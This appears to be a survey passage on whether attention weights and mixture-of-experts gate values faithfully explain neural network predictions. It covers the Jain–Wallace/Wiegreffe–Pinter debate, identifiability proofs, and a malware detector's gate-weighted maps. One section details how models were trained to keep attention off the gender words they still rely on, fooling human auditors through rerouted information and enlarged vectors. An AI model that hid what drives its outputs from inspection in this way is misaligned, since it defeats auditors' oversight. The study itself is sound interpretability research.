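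That instability counts against faithfulness only if networks that make the same predictions must also reach them in the same way, which is the "model assumption" that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Each seed produces a different network, and two networks might reach the same label in different ways, with each heatmap correct for its own network. According to Bibal and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg trace the whole 2019 disagreement to such assumptions. Jain and Wallace compare explanations of similar decisions on individual texts, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's approach is closer to comparing whole models.

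### Lending the weights to a simpler model

The third test checks whether attention weights are useful to a model without access to context. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM and the attention module with a single layer that processes each word separately. They made this simpler model average its word vectors using weights supplied from outside the model, in both training and testing. If those weights pick out informative words, the simpler model should perform well.

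| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model scored higher on all four datasets with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it also slightly outperformed a full BiLSTM with uniform attention (0.905 against 0.879 on IMDb). Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights aren't arbitrary and encode a model-independent measure of word importance.

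The first half of that conclusion seems right, since arbitrary weights would not have helped the simple model. The second half is about the words and the task, whereas faithfulness is about one particular network. Weights that highlight useless words can also score highly in this test, because the BiLSTM reads the whole text before computing the weights and can encode its prediction in them. Suppose it always attended to a full stop in negative reviews and to a comma in positive ones. The simple model would soon learn that full stops mean "negative" and would score very well, even though neither mark expresses an opinion of the film.

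The bottom row comes from models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to attend differently. On IMDb and SST, the simple model did much worse with their weights than with uniform ones, even though the adversarial models themselves classified well. This is probably because the adversarial models use context. A BiLSTM that attends to "the" can learn to store the sentiment of a nearby "dreadful" in the vector at "the", but the simple model has only the word "the" at that position.

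Anaemia is the exception, because the adversarial weights performed as well there as the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to a few indicative words that are hard to avoid, which kept the adversary's attention closer to the original. But the difference in divergence (0.576 on Anaemia and 0.615 on IMDb) seems too small to explain the difference in F1 scores (0.932 and 0.700).

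### Training a whole model to diverge

The last test repairs the fault that Wiegreffe and Pinter found in the per-instance search. They train a complete second model, $\mathcal{M}_a$, to make the same predictions as the base model $\mathcal{M}_b$ while attending to different words. For each text $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}_a, \mathcal{M}_b)^{(i)} = \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}_a^{(i)}, \hat{y}_b^{(i)}\big) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)}\big)$$

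Training minimises this number. The first term penalises predictions that differ from the base model's, and the second rewards attention that differs. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. If the base model gives a word a weight of 0.001 and the adversary puts all its attention there, the KL term is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. With $\lambda = 0.0008$, that offsets the penalty for a change of about 0.0055 in the predicted probability. The adversary uses the same parameters for every text, so its attention weights can't be set separately for each review.

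Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries with many values of $\lambda$. These are some of the results, averaged over the test texts:

| Dataset | $\lambda$ | F1 | Prediction change (TVD) | Attention divergence (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| IMDb | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| IMDb | 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |
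| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Diabetes | 0.005 | 0.645 | 0.067 | 0.693 |

With $\lambda = 0$, nothing pushes attention away from the original, and a model that merely copies the predictions ends up with similar attention too. The result that Wiegreffe and Pinter highlight for IMDb is the next row. That adversary has an F1 of 0.906, as good as the base model's 0.902, and its attention diverges by 0.405 on average, out of a possible 0.693. (The adversary whose weights guided the simple model is a different one, trained with $\lambda = 0.001$.)

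Both sides can cite this result in their favor. Jain and Wallace had conceded that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under any real attention module, but the result shows a real module producing very different weights and predicting just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that they have confirmed the original hypothesis for some tasks, and that this should caution anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation of a prediction.

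Jain and Wallace's per-instance search, however, reached higher divergences than the trained adversary for a smaller change in the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this result "a considerable exaggeration" of how easily attention can be manipulated. In their example, a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the search puts all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary, which could not move as far from the base model, leaves several words with weights above 0.1.

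The full results make the IMDb case look worse for attention than the highlighted row does. A slightly larger $\lambda$ raises the divergence to 0.615 and lowers F1 by only 0.001. Even at a divergence of 0.691, where the two models attend to almost entirely different words, the adversary's F1 of 0.888 is still above the 0.879 of the model with uniform weights. SST is similar, and Wiegreffe and Pinter note that divergence there can rise with almost no harm to the predictions. On Diabetes, by contrast, F1 has dropped to 0.690 by the time the divergence reaches 0.646, which is below the F1 with uniform weights.

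Wiegreffe and Pinter summarise each dataset as a curve, with divergence on the horizontal axis and prediction change on the vertical. If the curve stays flat for a long stretch before climbing, attention is easy to manipulate. An immediate climb means that attention can't move far without changing the predictions, which supports its use as an explanation. Most of their curves have the first shape, and positive Diabetes summaries come closest to the second.

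Replacing the per-instance search with a trained adversary creates a further difficulty for the test. The per-instance search kept the hidden states fixed and tested whether the same model could have used other weights. The trained adversary has its own encoder, so its hidden states differ from the base model's, and its attention may be a good account of its own computation. Its existence shows that the task and the architecture allow more than one pattern of attention. It can't show that the base model's weights are an inaccurate account of the base model's computation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's own second objection implies that we shouldn't expect it to.

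### Jain's clarifications

Jain's post predates these experiments but raises a question they leave open. Jain and Wiegreffe later summarised the post in a joint talk. In it, Jain admits that he and Wallace assumed any explanation must be faithful and did not make this clear enough. He also grants that a long tail of tiny weights can artificially lower Kendall's tau.

On the first objection, Jain agrees that the attention model, not the heatmap, is the proper object of study, but he asks why papers then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. His point is fair, because a heatmap shows the weights for one text without the parameters that computed them. This detaches the weights from the model in much the same way as the experiment that Wiegreffe and Pinter criticise.

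Jain's answer to the second objection is more important. He agrees that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asks whether attention shows which one the model used.

In one bAbI story, John and Sandra both travel to the garden. With the averaging encoder, both occurrences of "garden" have the same vector and therefore get the same weight, so the attention weights don't distinguish the two causes. With a BiLSTM, the vectors differ, and the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9. The average would then come mostly from the second position, but the vector there may also contain information from the first sentence, so the weights don't establish which words supplied its content.

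Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this limit in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a 2020 article for general readers. They describe a vector at the word "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". A high weight on that vector, they say, would not mean that "movie" alone was important. They also repeat that alternative weights exist but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, and they warn against a one-size-fits-all answer. By then, neither side was defending the claim that the dark words in a heatmap are the ones that caused the prediction.

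### The 2023 retrospective

In December 2023, a workshop at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, invited researchers with conflicting papers to give talks together. According to NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research*, an account by one of the organisers, the speakers met several times beforehand to prepare. Jain and Wiegreffe, one of the pairs, had already worked together on a model that selects part of a text and then classifies from the selection.

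Jain and Wiegreffe had both wanted faithful explanations of individual predictions, and both had searched for adversarial attention and found it, with varying success. They now agreed that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the dataset and the model, and that different valid experiments can lead to different views. They concluded that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions.

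Positive Diabetes summaries are the best candidate for such conditions. The task needs attention, the adversarial models' predictions change substantially when their attention weights are moved, and the learned weights help a simpler model more than on any other dataset. Yet the weights on negative summaries vary widely when only the random seed changes. A heatmap could therefore be informative for one class but not the other, even within a single model.

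Jain and Wiegreffe also said that faithfulness is hard to evaluate because there is no ground truth, so researchers have to persuade their audience that their chosen requirements are meaningful. This applies to their own work, where "hard to manipulate" is a chosen requirement. They showed how even people who accept it can draw opposite conclusions from the divergence curves. A steep curve suggests that the predictions depend on the attention weights. But the changes in prediction are small in absolute terms (from 0.011 to 0.039 on IMDb), and attention varies a lot between seeds, so the same curve can also count against attention.

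They wrote that attention "is no longer very useful for instance-level explanations", meaning explanations of single predictions. They linked this to a change in the tasks that researchers care about, citing examples such as MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Highlighting a few words in a film review could in principle explain its label, because the review contains the evidence for it. Most exam questions don't contain their answers, so highlighting parts of one does little to explain how a model answered it. Transformers add another problem because they produce so many attention weights. One common shortcut for BERT, an early transformer, is to keep only the last layer's attention from one special token and combine the heads, which ignores what earlier layers did.

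Two experts gave this judgement in a talk, without presenting a new experiment to support it. They did not dismiss attention altogether, and pointed to studies in which particular heads track grammatical relations or help a model copy earlier text, and to one in which attention to the key entities in a question predicts whether the model will answer correctly. These studies show how models work in general or how attention can be used to predict their errors. Neither use requires that the attention weights on a particular text explain the model's output for that text.

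### What stayed in dispute

The retrospective did not settle whether changing the weights by hand is a legitimate experiment. Grimsley and colleagues, whom Bibal and colleagues discuss, argue that nobody can isolate the link between attention and output from the rest of the network, so attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation. In a single-layer classifier, however, researchers can hold the hidden states fixed and change only the weights, as Jain and Wallace did. The model would never produce the resulting combination of states and weights by itself. Some researchers consider this normal for an intervention, while others consider it a reason to discard the result.

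Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only binary classification of single English texts and left question answering and translation for future work. Vashishth and colleagues, also in the survey, found that altering the learned weights clearly harms performance when a task involves a second text, as in translation or inference between sentences. The 2019 results may therefore make attention look less important than it is in other tasks. Liu and colleagues thought the debate was premature because the field had no good definition of an explanation and no good way to evaluate one.

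Later papers have not settled the debate. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that most of the evidence comes from encoder models doing classification, while the language models now in wide use generate text one token at a time.

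## Models trained to keep attention off the words they use

Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights did not come from a model. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary did compute its own weights, but nobody knew which words it relied on, so its heatmaps may have been accurate. Danish Pruthi, Mansi Gupta and three colleagues avoided both problems in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They picked words that a classifier needs to score well, then trained the classifier to give those words almost no attention. The classifier computes these weights itself, and an auditor who inspected it would see the same ones.

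### Words the model needs

The main task is to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies. Over 80% of the surgeons in the data are men. The team strengthened the link between gender and occupation by keeping only one in ten female surgeons and one in ten male physicians, which leaves at least 40 men for every woman among the surgeons. Words such as "she" and "Ms." are then useful clues to occupation. A BiLSTM classified 96.4% of the biographies correctly with these words in place and 93.3% after the team made them gender-neutral.

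If a model still reaches 96.4% accuracy after training has pushed its attention off the gender words, it must still be using them. First names and other leftover clues can't explain the 3.1-point gap between this result and the neutral version's, because the neutral version contains them too. But the gap is only about 156 of the 5,037 test biographies, so it shows that the model uses gender for some people, not that gender decided any particular prediction.

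Gender identification is a cleaner test because the team labelled Wikipedia biographies as female or male purely by their pronouns. A BiLSTM gets 100% accuracy with the pronouns and 63.3% without them. For sentiment, the team added the opening sentence of a random Wikipedia page to each film review and designated the whole review as words attention should avoid. Without the review, accuracy is about 50%, the same as guessing. In the last task, the model reads a recommendation letter and predicts whether a graduate programme admitted the student. The designated words are the student's rank and percentile.

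The team trained an embedding model, a BiLSTM and BERT on each task. The embedding model, the simplest of the three, applies attention directly to the words' own vectors, so no vector contains information about neighbouring words.

### The penalty

Training normally minimises a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that measures errors on the task. The team added a penalty to it:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \log(1 - A)$$

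Here $A$ is the total attention on the designated words. If those words receive half the attention, the penalty is $0.69\lambda$. At 1% it is $0.01\lambda$, and it grows without limit as $A$ approaches 1. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.1 or 1. The formula doesn't specify where the attention should go instead, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss rewarded any departure from a base model's weights.

For BERT, which has many heads, the team penalised attention on the designated words, either averaged over all heads or in the single head where it was highest. The second version accounts for an auditor who inspects the heads one by one.

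The team saved each model at several points during training. They considered only the versions within 2% of the original accuracy and kept the one with the lowest attention on the designated words. This selection partly explains both the small losses in accuracy and the large drops in attention.

### Results and failures

The table gives results for $\lambda = 0.1$, all in percent. "Attention" means the share on the designated words, averaged over heads for BERT.

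| Task | Model | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, no penalty | Attention, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Attention, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Embedding | 93.8 | 96.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 4.6 |
| Occupation | BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 |
| Gender | Embedding | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 3.4 |
| Gender | BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
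| Sentiment | Embedding | 48.9 | 70.7 | 48.4 | 67.9 | 36.4 |
| Sentiment | BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.9 | under 0.01 |
| Letters | BiLSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 76.9 | 3.9 |

In occupation prediction, the BiLSTM's attention on gender words fell from 50.3% to 0.08% while its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The contrast was even sharper in gender identification.

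Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated most of the experiments with five random seeds each. The main finding held, although the mild penalty reduced attention less than in the original paper. Their BiLSTM's attention on gender words fell from 44.1% to 3.7% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and to 0.015% with $\lambda = 1$. Accuracy stayed between 96.5% and 96.7%.

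On the sentiment task, however, the BiLSTM lost 16 points of accuracy. The embedding model kept most of its accuracy only by keeping most of its attention on the review, and with $\lambda = 1$ it did no better than guessing. BERT lost no accuracy. The team guessed that the two smaller models had too few parameters to lower the attention and stay accurate. But when Habacker and colleagues enlarged the word vectors from 128 numbers to 256 and then 512, accuracy dropped much as before.

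They suggest instead that the other tasks leave substitutes among the permitted words, such as the name "Mark" in a biography, while a random Wikipedia sentence has no bearing on the film. This can't be the whole explanation, because a BiLSTM given only the permitted words reaches just 63.3% in gender identification, while the penalised one reached 100%. The layout of the texts is probably part of the cause. Pronouns are scattered through a biography with permitted words right beside them, and the model has to pass on only one fact from each. In a review, the penalised words are all together, so the model has to carry the sentiment into a different sentence.

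BERT's success on the same task is weaker evidence than it looks. BERT classifies from a special token at the start of the text, and the team blocked attention between designated and permitted words but let this token attend to both. Habacker and colleagues learned from the team that the penalty covered only the last of BERT's twelve layers. In the other eleven, the token could attend freely to the review and pass information from it to later layers.

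The team describe the sentiment task as the only outlier, but the BiLSTM's results on the letters also look like one. Its attention barely changed with $\lambda = 0.1$. With $\lambda = 1$, attention on rank and percentile fell almost to zero, but accuracy dropped to 74.2%, slightly below that of a model without those words. That BiLSTM may have stopped using the words. Habacker and colleagues could not check this because the letters are private.

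### The human study

The team tested whether the manipulated weights would mislead people by showing biographies, predictions and highlighted words to three graduate students unfamiliar with the work. Each student saw 50 examples from each of three BiLSTMs: an ordinary one, an adversarial one like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, and one trained with the new penalty. All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender.

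The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary model's highlights, and 0% when they saw the penalised model's or the adversary's. The students agreed with one another almost perfectly.

The wording of the question makes the 0% less striking. Students who answered "no" were saying that they had "no reason to suspect that the gender influenced the prediction", which is a fair answer from someone who sees only "medicine" highlighted. It doesn't mean they were convinced the model ignored gender.

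After each set of 50, the students also rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary model averaged 3.00, the penalised model 2.67 and the adversary 1.00. With three raters, the difference between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point from one student. The adversary usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, which looked wrong to the students, while the new penalty leaves attention on words like "medicine" that plausibly matter.

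Habacker and colleagues left the study out of their replication because they thought so small a sample added nothing. Bibal and colleagues cite the work as proof that a plausible explanation need not be faithful. The small sample is less of a problem for that conclusion, since one clear case is enough to establish it, but it leaves open how often real auditors would be fooled. An auditor who changed "Ms." to "Mr." and checked whether the prediction changed would not be relying on the attention weights.

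### Where the information went

The BiLSTM moved information between words before attention weighted them. In "Ms. X practices medicine", the hidden state at "practices" can record that the person is a woman. When attention falls on "practices", the heatmap highlights that word, but the output layer still receives the person's gender.

To check this, the team took the gender-identification models trained with the penalty, set their attention on the pronouns to exactly zero, and ran them again. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. The embedding model's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

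The BiLSTM's result was almost inevitable, because its attention on the pronouns was already so close to zero that removing what remained could hardly matter. The embedding model's collapse is more surprising, because nearly everything it used to classify the biographies came through the few percent of attention that training had left on the pronouns.

It did this with larger vectors. Each word contributes its weight $\alpha_t$ times its value $v_t$ to the model's score. If training cuts a pronoun's weight from 0.992 to 0.008, $v_t$ has to grow 124-fold for the contribution to stay the same. Keeping only the label the same requires less growth, since the pronoun just has to outweigh the other words. The team measured the pronouns' vectors during training and found that they grew considerably longer in the embedding model but not in the BiLSTM.

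These models score each word by the dot product of its vector with a learned query vector, so extra length lowers a word's score if its vector points away from the query. A vector of 128 numbers can easily point away from the query and still extend far in the direction that the output layer reads. The BiLSTM has less scope for this, because every number in an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1.

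Larger vectors are easier to detect than information that has moved between positions. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of each vector after multiplying it by its weight, rather than looking at the weight alone. In the embedding model, this measure would reveal a pronoun with a tiny weight and a huge vector. In the BiLSTM, it would still point to "practices", as the heatmap does, because that position supplies the signal even though the information came from another word.

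The team showed that the route also depends on the random seed, using tasks that turn one sequence into another. They trained models to copy a sequence, reverse it, or swap the words in each pair, so they knew which input word determined each output word. Ordinary attention put 94% to 99% of its weight on that word. In the reversal task, the strong penalty cut this to 0.01% and accuracy stayed at 99.8%, compared with 88.1% for a model with equal attention weights.

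With some seeds, these manipulated models shifted their attention one or two positions away from the right word. With others, they put all of it on the first hidden state, which then had to encode the whole sequence. Someone who knew about the shift could still read the first kind of heatmap by moving the weights back, but the second kind can't be decoded. An auditor can't tell in advance which kind training will produce.

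Attention was harder to manipulate in English-to-German translation. The mild penalty reduced attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0%, while BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. The strong penalty reduced attention to 1.1%, but BLEU fell to 20.6. This fits the finding by Vashishth and colleagues that attention matters more in translation than in classifying a single text. Still, even the model trained with the strong penalty scored higher than one with equal attention weights (18.5).

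### Does ordinary training do the same?

The team's results show that training can make attention weights uninformative with little or no loss of accuracy, so nobody can rely on a heatmap without knowing the model's training objective. But the team added their penalty deliberately, and the results don't show that ordinary training has the same effect. Determining whether the penalties used to train MoE routers do anything similar to gate values requires separate evidence.

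When the team trained models without the penalty, attention often fell on the words the models used. In gender identification, the embedding model and the BiLSTM put at least 96.8% of their attention on the pronouns that defined the label. In the occupation data, gender words made up 6.5% of the text but got about half of the attention in the same two kinds of model. An auditor who looked at those weights would have correctly suspected the bias.

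The sentiment task is less reassuring. The review makes up 45.5% of the text and contains all the useful information, but the ordinary embedding model gave it only 48.4% of the attention. In the replication by Habacker and colleagues, ordinary BERT models gave the review an average of 17.4% of their attention with the original code and 68.7% with a new implementation, although accuracy was nearly the same (91.8% and 91.2%). None of these models was trained with an attention penalty. The last layer's weights are a poor guide to what BERT used, probably because its special token already contains information from the text, gathered in earlier layers.

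In transformers, a token's attention weight and its contribution can also differ without anyone intending it. According to *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), some tokens that get little attention have very large value vectors, the vectors that attention averages, and so contribute far more than their weights suggest. This might be useful, since a model could use large value vectors to pass on information it always needs and reserve attention for inputs that matter only sometimes.

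Tokens can also receive a lot of attention while contributing little. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examines "sink" tokens, usually the first in a text, which receive attention from many positions. Their value vectors are typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head, so these tokens contribute much less than their attention weights suggest.

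Ordinary attention can still be useful. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, tested seven ways of highlighting words by training a "student" model to predict a "teacher" model's outputs. The student saw the highlights during training but not at test time, so the highlights could not give away the teacher's answer, as they could in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with borrowed weights. In text classification, attention and integrated gradients helped students most. One of the two training methods pulled the student's own attention towards the highlighted words, which may have suited attention-based highlights. Even so, the result is hard to explain unless the teacher's attention contained information about how the teacher classified texts.

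## How a gate value differs from an attention weight

Shokouhinejad and colleagues explain their malware detector's verdicts by multiplying each expert's edge scores by that expert's gate value and adding the results into one map. Gate values differ mathematically from attention weights, partly to the gate's advantage, so the experiments above are not reason enough to distrust that map. The detector is also simple enough that we can work out when the map is right.

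### When a gate-weighted map is right

Each expert $e$ outputs two numbers, $o_e$, one for "benign" and one for "malicious". In the most accurate version of the detector, the router keeps two of the six experts and scales their gate values $\alpha_e$ to add up to 1. The combined output and the map have the same form:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_e \alpha_e\, o_e, \qquad \beta_j = \sum_e \alpha_e\, \beta_{e,j}$$

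Here $\beta_{e,j}$ is the importance of edge $j$ to expert $e$. These edge scores come from Integrated Gradients, which adds up an output's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. If the weights stay fixed, the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. The map is therefore exactly what Integrated Gradients would give for the combined output, provided that the edge scores keep the scale of the experts' outputs and the gates do not depend on the edges.

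An optional step in the method, which puts every expert's edge scores on a common scale to make the experts easier to compare, breaks the first condition. Suppose expert A has a gate value of 0.8 and gives two edges scores of 0.3 and 0.2, while expert B has a gate value of 0.2 and gives them 1 and 4. The weighted sums are 0.44 and 0.96, so the second edge matters more. Rescaling each expert's scores to add up to 1 before weighting them changes A's scores to 0.6 and 0.4 and B's to 0.2 and 0.8. The weighted sums are then 0.52 and 0.48, so the order flips. This happens because rescaling removes the difference in size between the experts' scores, and B's were ten times as large as A's in total.

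The second condition never holds strictly, since the router computes the gates from the same graph. The output's full sensitivity to an input feature $x$ has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x} = \sum_e \alpha_e \frac{\partial o_e}{\partial x} + \sum_e o_e \frac{\partial \alpha_e}{\partial x}$$

The map covers only the first sum. If an edge mattered because it shifted weight from one expert to another, that effect is missing.

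Shokouhinejad and colleagues tested their maps by measuring how often the prediction changed when they removed the highlighted part of the graph, and how often it changed when they kept only that part. Of five versions of the detector, the top-2 version with a load-balancing loss did best. But they trained each version separately, so the better score may come from a different detector rather than from better weighting. A test of the gates themselves would combine the same edge scores from one trained detector in several ways, for example with the gate values and with equal weights.

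A version that weighted all six experts equally classified 92.31% of the test programs correctly, compared with 93.59% for the best version, a difference of about two programs. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded datasets on which equal attention weights did almost as well as learned ones. By that standard, this task is poorly suited to testing whether gate weights are meaningful.

### A weight is half of a contribution

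In a language model, an expert's output is a vector, and a natural measure of the expert's contribution is the norm (length) of that vector after weighting, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$. As with attention, a smaller weight can accompany a larger contribution. For example, a gate value of 0.8 on an output of norm 0.5 gives 0.4, while 0.2 on an output of norm 5 gives 1.0. Shokouhinejad and colleagues interpret one expert's higher average gate values as a "stronger contribution" to the decision, but this follows only if the experts' outputs are about equally large.

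*Attention is Not Only a Weight* measured the vectors that attention weights multiply, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and all 144 heads of a standard BERT model. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vectors' norms averaged 22% of the mean norm. If that variation were unrelated to the weights, it would make them only moderately less accurate as a guide to how much each token contributes. For BERT's separator token, however, the rank correlation between weight and norm was −0.69, so the tokens that received the most attention tended to have the shortest vectors. Earlier studies had found large attention weights on this token, but most of that attention contributed very little. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

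The norms also contained information that the weights lacked. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), but attention weights were hardly related to frequency (0.06). In German-to-English translation, matching each English word to the German word with the largest weighted vector, rather than the one with the largest weight, cut the alignment error rate in the best layer from 29.8 to 25.0.

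The cancellation in BERT doesn't imply that a router's gate values and its experts' output norms cancel in the same way, but there is some evidence from another kind of gate. Most current dense models have a gated feed-forward block, which multiplies each of its internal numbers by a gate. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran pairs of true and false sentences through small models, froze either the gates or the numbers they multiply at their average for the pair, and measured how well a later layer's vectors separated true sentences from false ones. In six of seven models, freezing the multiplied numbers changed this separation more than freezing the gates did. In Qwen2.5-3B, the changes were 0.064 and 0.008, respectively, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its gates aren't routers, but it suggests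 that a gate can be the less informative factor in a product.

### Trading scale between a gate and its expert

The layer's output depends only on the products $g_i E_i(x)$. Multiplying a gate by a constant $c$ and dividing its expert's output by $c$ therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged. For example, 0.8 × 0.5 and 0.08 × 5 are both 0.4. An expert's last step is multiplication by a matrix, so dividing that matrix by $c$ divides the expert's output by $c$. If gates were unrestricted multipliers, their size would be arbitrary, and two models that behave identically on every input could have very different gate values.

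Similarly, an attention layer's parameters can change without changing the function it computes. Henry (2026), in the conference talk *On the Identifiability of Transformer Self-Attention*, describes continuous families of equivalent parameter matrices. For instance, doubling the matrix that produces the value vectors and halving the one that follows it leaves the layer's output unchanged. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* avoids this ambiguity by measuring each vector after it has passed through both matrices.

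Softmax normalisation blocks the trade for most routers, because raising one gate lowers the others. This can be derived from the gate formula with a small example. Take a token with two selected experts and gate values of 0.8 and 0.2. Adding $\ln 4$ to the second expert's score quadruples its share before normalisation, so both gates become 0.5. Dividing that expert's output by 4 to compensate gives

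$$0.5\,E_1 + 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} E_2 = 0.5\,E_1 + 0.125\,E_2 = 0.625\,(0.8\,E_1 + 0.2\,E_2)$$

The output keeps its direction but is only 62.5% as long. For a token whose gate values were 0.2 and 0.8, the same change leaves the output about 29% as long. Because the shortening differs from token to token, no fixed correction to the experts can undo it, so normalised gates are less arbitrary than free multipliers.

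Vicidomini describes a step in Gemma-2, a dense model, that rescales a layer's output to a standard length before passing it on. If an MoE layer had the same step, the rescaling would undo the effect of any change to the gates that altered only the output's length. The layer would then compute the same function wherever the selection of experts stayed the same.

Normalisation fixes the total of the gates but not the size of the experts' outputs, so the expert with the largest gate may still not contribute the most. When only one expert is selected, as in the top-1 version of the malware detector, normalisation makes the gate exactly 1 on every input, so its size carries no information.

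Even the norm of an expert's contribution is an imperfect measure of its effect on the prediction. If one expert adds a vector of norm 1.0 and another adds one of norm 0.4 in the opposite direction, their sum has norm 0.6, so the second expert has reduced the output. Later layers may also make little use of a long vector's direction, in which case the expert changes the layer's output a lot but the prediction only a little.

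### Can the output identify the weights?

Weights are identifiable if only one set of them produces a given output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that attention weights often fail this test when a text is longer than the head dimension, the number of dimensions in a head's value vectors. In BERT, that number is 64. The argument runs as follows:

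1. For one token, the head returns $\sum_j a_j t_j$, a weighted sum with one vector $t_j$ per position. All these vectors lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions.
2. With more than 64 positions, some vectors are combinations of others. There are then non-zero changes $\tilde{a}$ to the weights with $\sum_j \tilde{a}_j t_j = 0$, and adding them leaves the output as it was.
3. The new weights must also add up to 1, so the changes must add up to 0. That costs one more dimension.
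4. The new weights can't be negative. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change keeps them above zero.

A text of 128 tokens leaves at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 dimensions in which the weights can move. Unlike most of the freedom that Jain and Wallace exploited, this freedom exists at the attention head itself, so using it changes nothing later in the network. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the alternative weights differ much from the originals, because weights close to zero can leave very little room for movement in some directions, as Brunner and colleagues note.

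They suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect and looking at the remainder, which they call effective attention. It generally equals ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the two correlate less as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, the subtraction removes the large attention weights on the separator token. This agrees with the small norms that *Attention is Not Only a Weight* found for the same token, although the norm-based measure works at any text length and also registers partial differences in size.

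Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the alternative weights must also be ones that the attention head could compute. A head computes its scores by multiplying query and key vectors, usually of 64 numbers each, which limits the tables of scores it can produce for a whole text. Brunner and colleagues' proof leaves out this limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the proof implies, though still not always unique. Their objection is an algebraic version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that the weights had been detached from the model. The objection also applies to routers, because an experimenter can pick new gate values for each token separately, while a router has to compute all of them with one matrix.

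#### An attempt to restore unique attention weights

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, try to defend attention as an explanation. Effective attention weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they are hard to read as shares of credit. Naim and Asher change the subtraction used to compute them so that the resulting weights, called "efficient attention", add up to 1. They also claim to prove that these weights are never negative.

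A small example contradicts that proof. Three tokens have the one-number vectors 0, 1 and 2, and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The only changes that preserve both the weighted sum and the total weight are multiples of (1, −2, 1). Removing the weights' component along that direction leaves about 0.818, 0.333 and −0.152. These weights still add to 1 and give a weighted sum of 0.03, but the third is negative.

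Naim and Asher are right that efficient attention is unique for a given set of vectors and a given layer output, because two sets of weights that produce the same output differ only in the part that the method removes. But they apply this result to Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries, which have their own encoders and match the base model only in their predictions. They call the remaining differences in efficient attention negligible, although by one of their own measures the distance on IMDb is 0.33 for the efficient weights and 0.029 for the predictions.

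Their method also has little to remove in these models. The Stanford sentences average 19 words, far fewer than the 256 numbers in each hidden state, so normally only one set of weights can produce a given output from the attention layer. Naim and Asher prove that efficient and ordinary attention are equal in that case. The adversaries' weights therefore remain very different, and something else in the model must explain the matching predictions.

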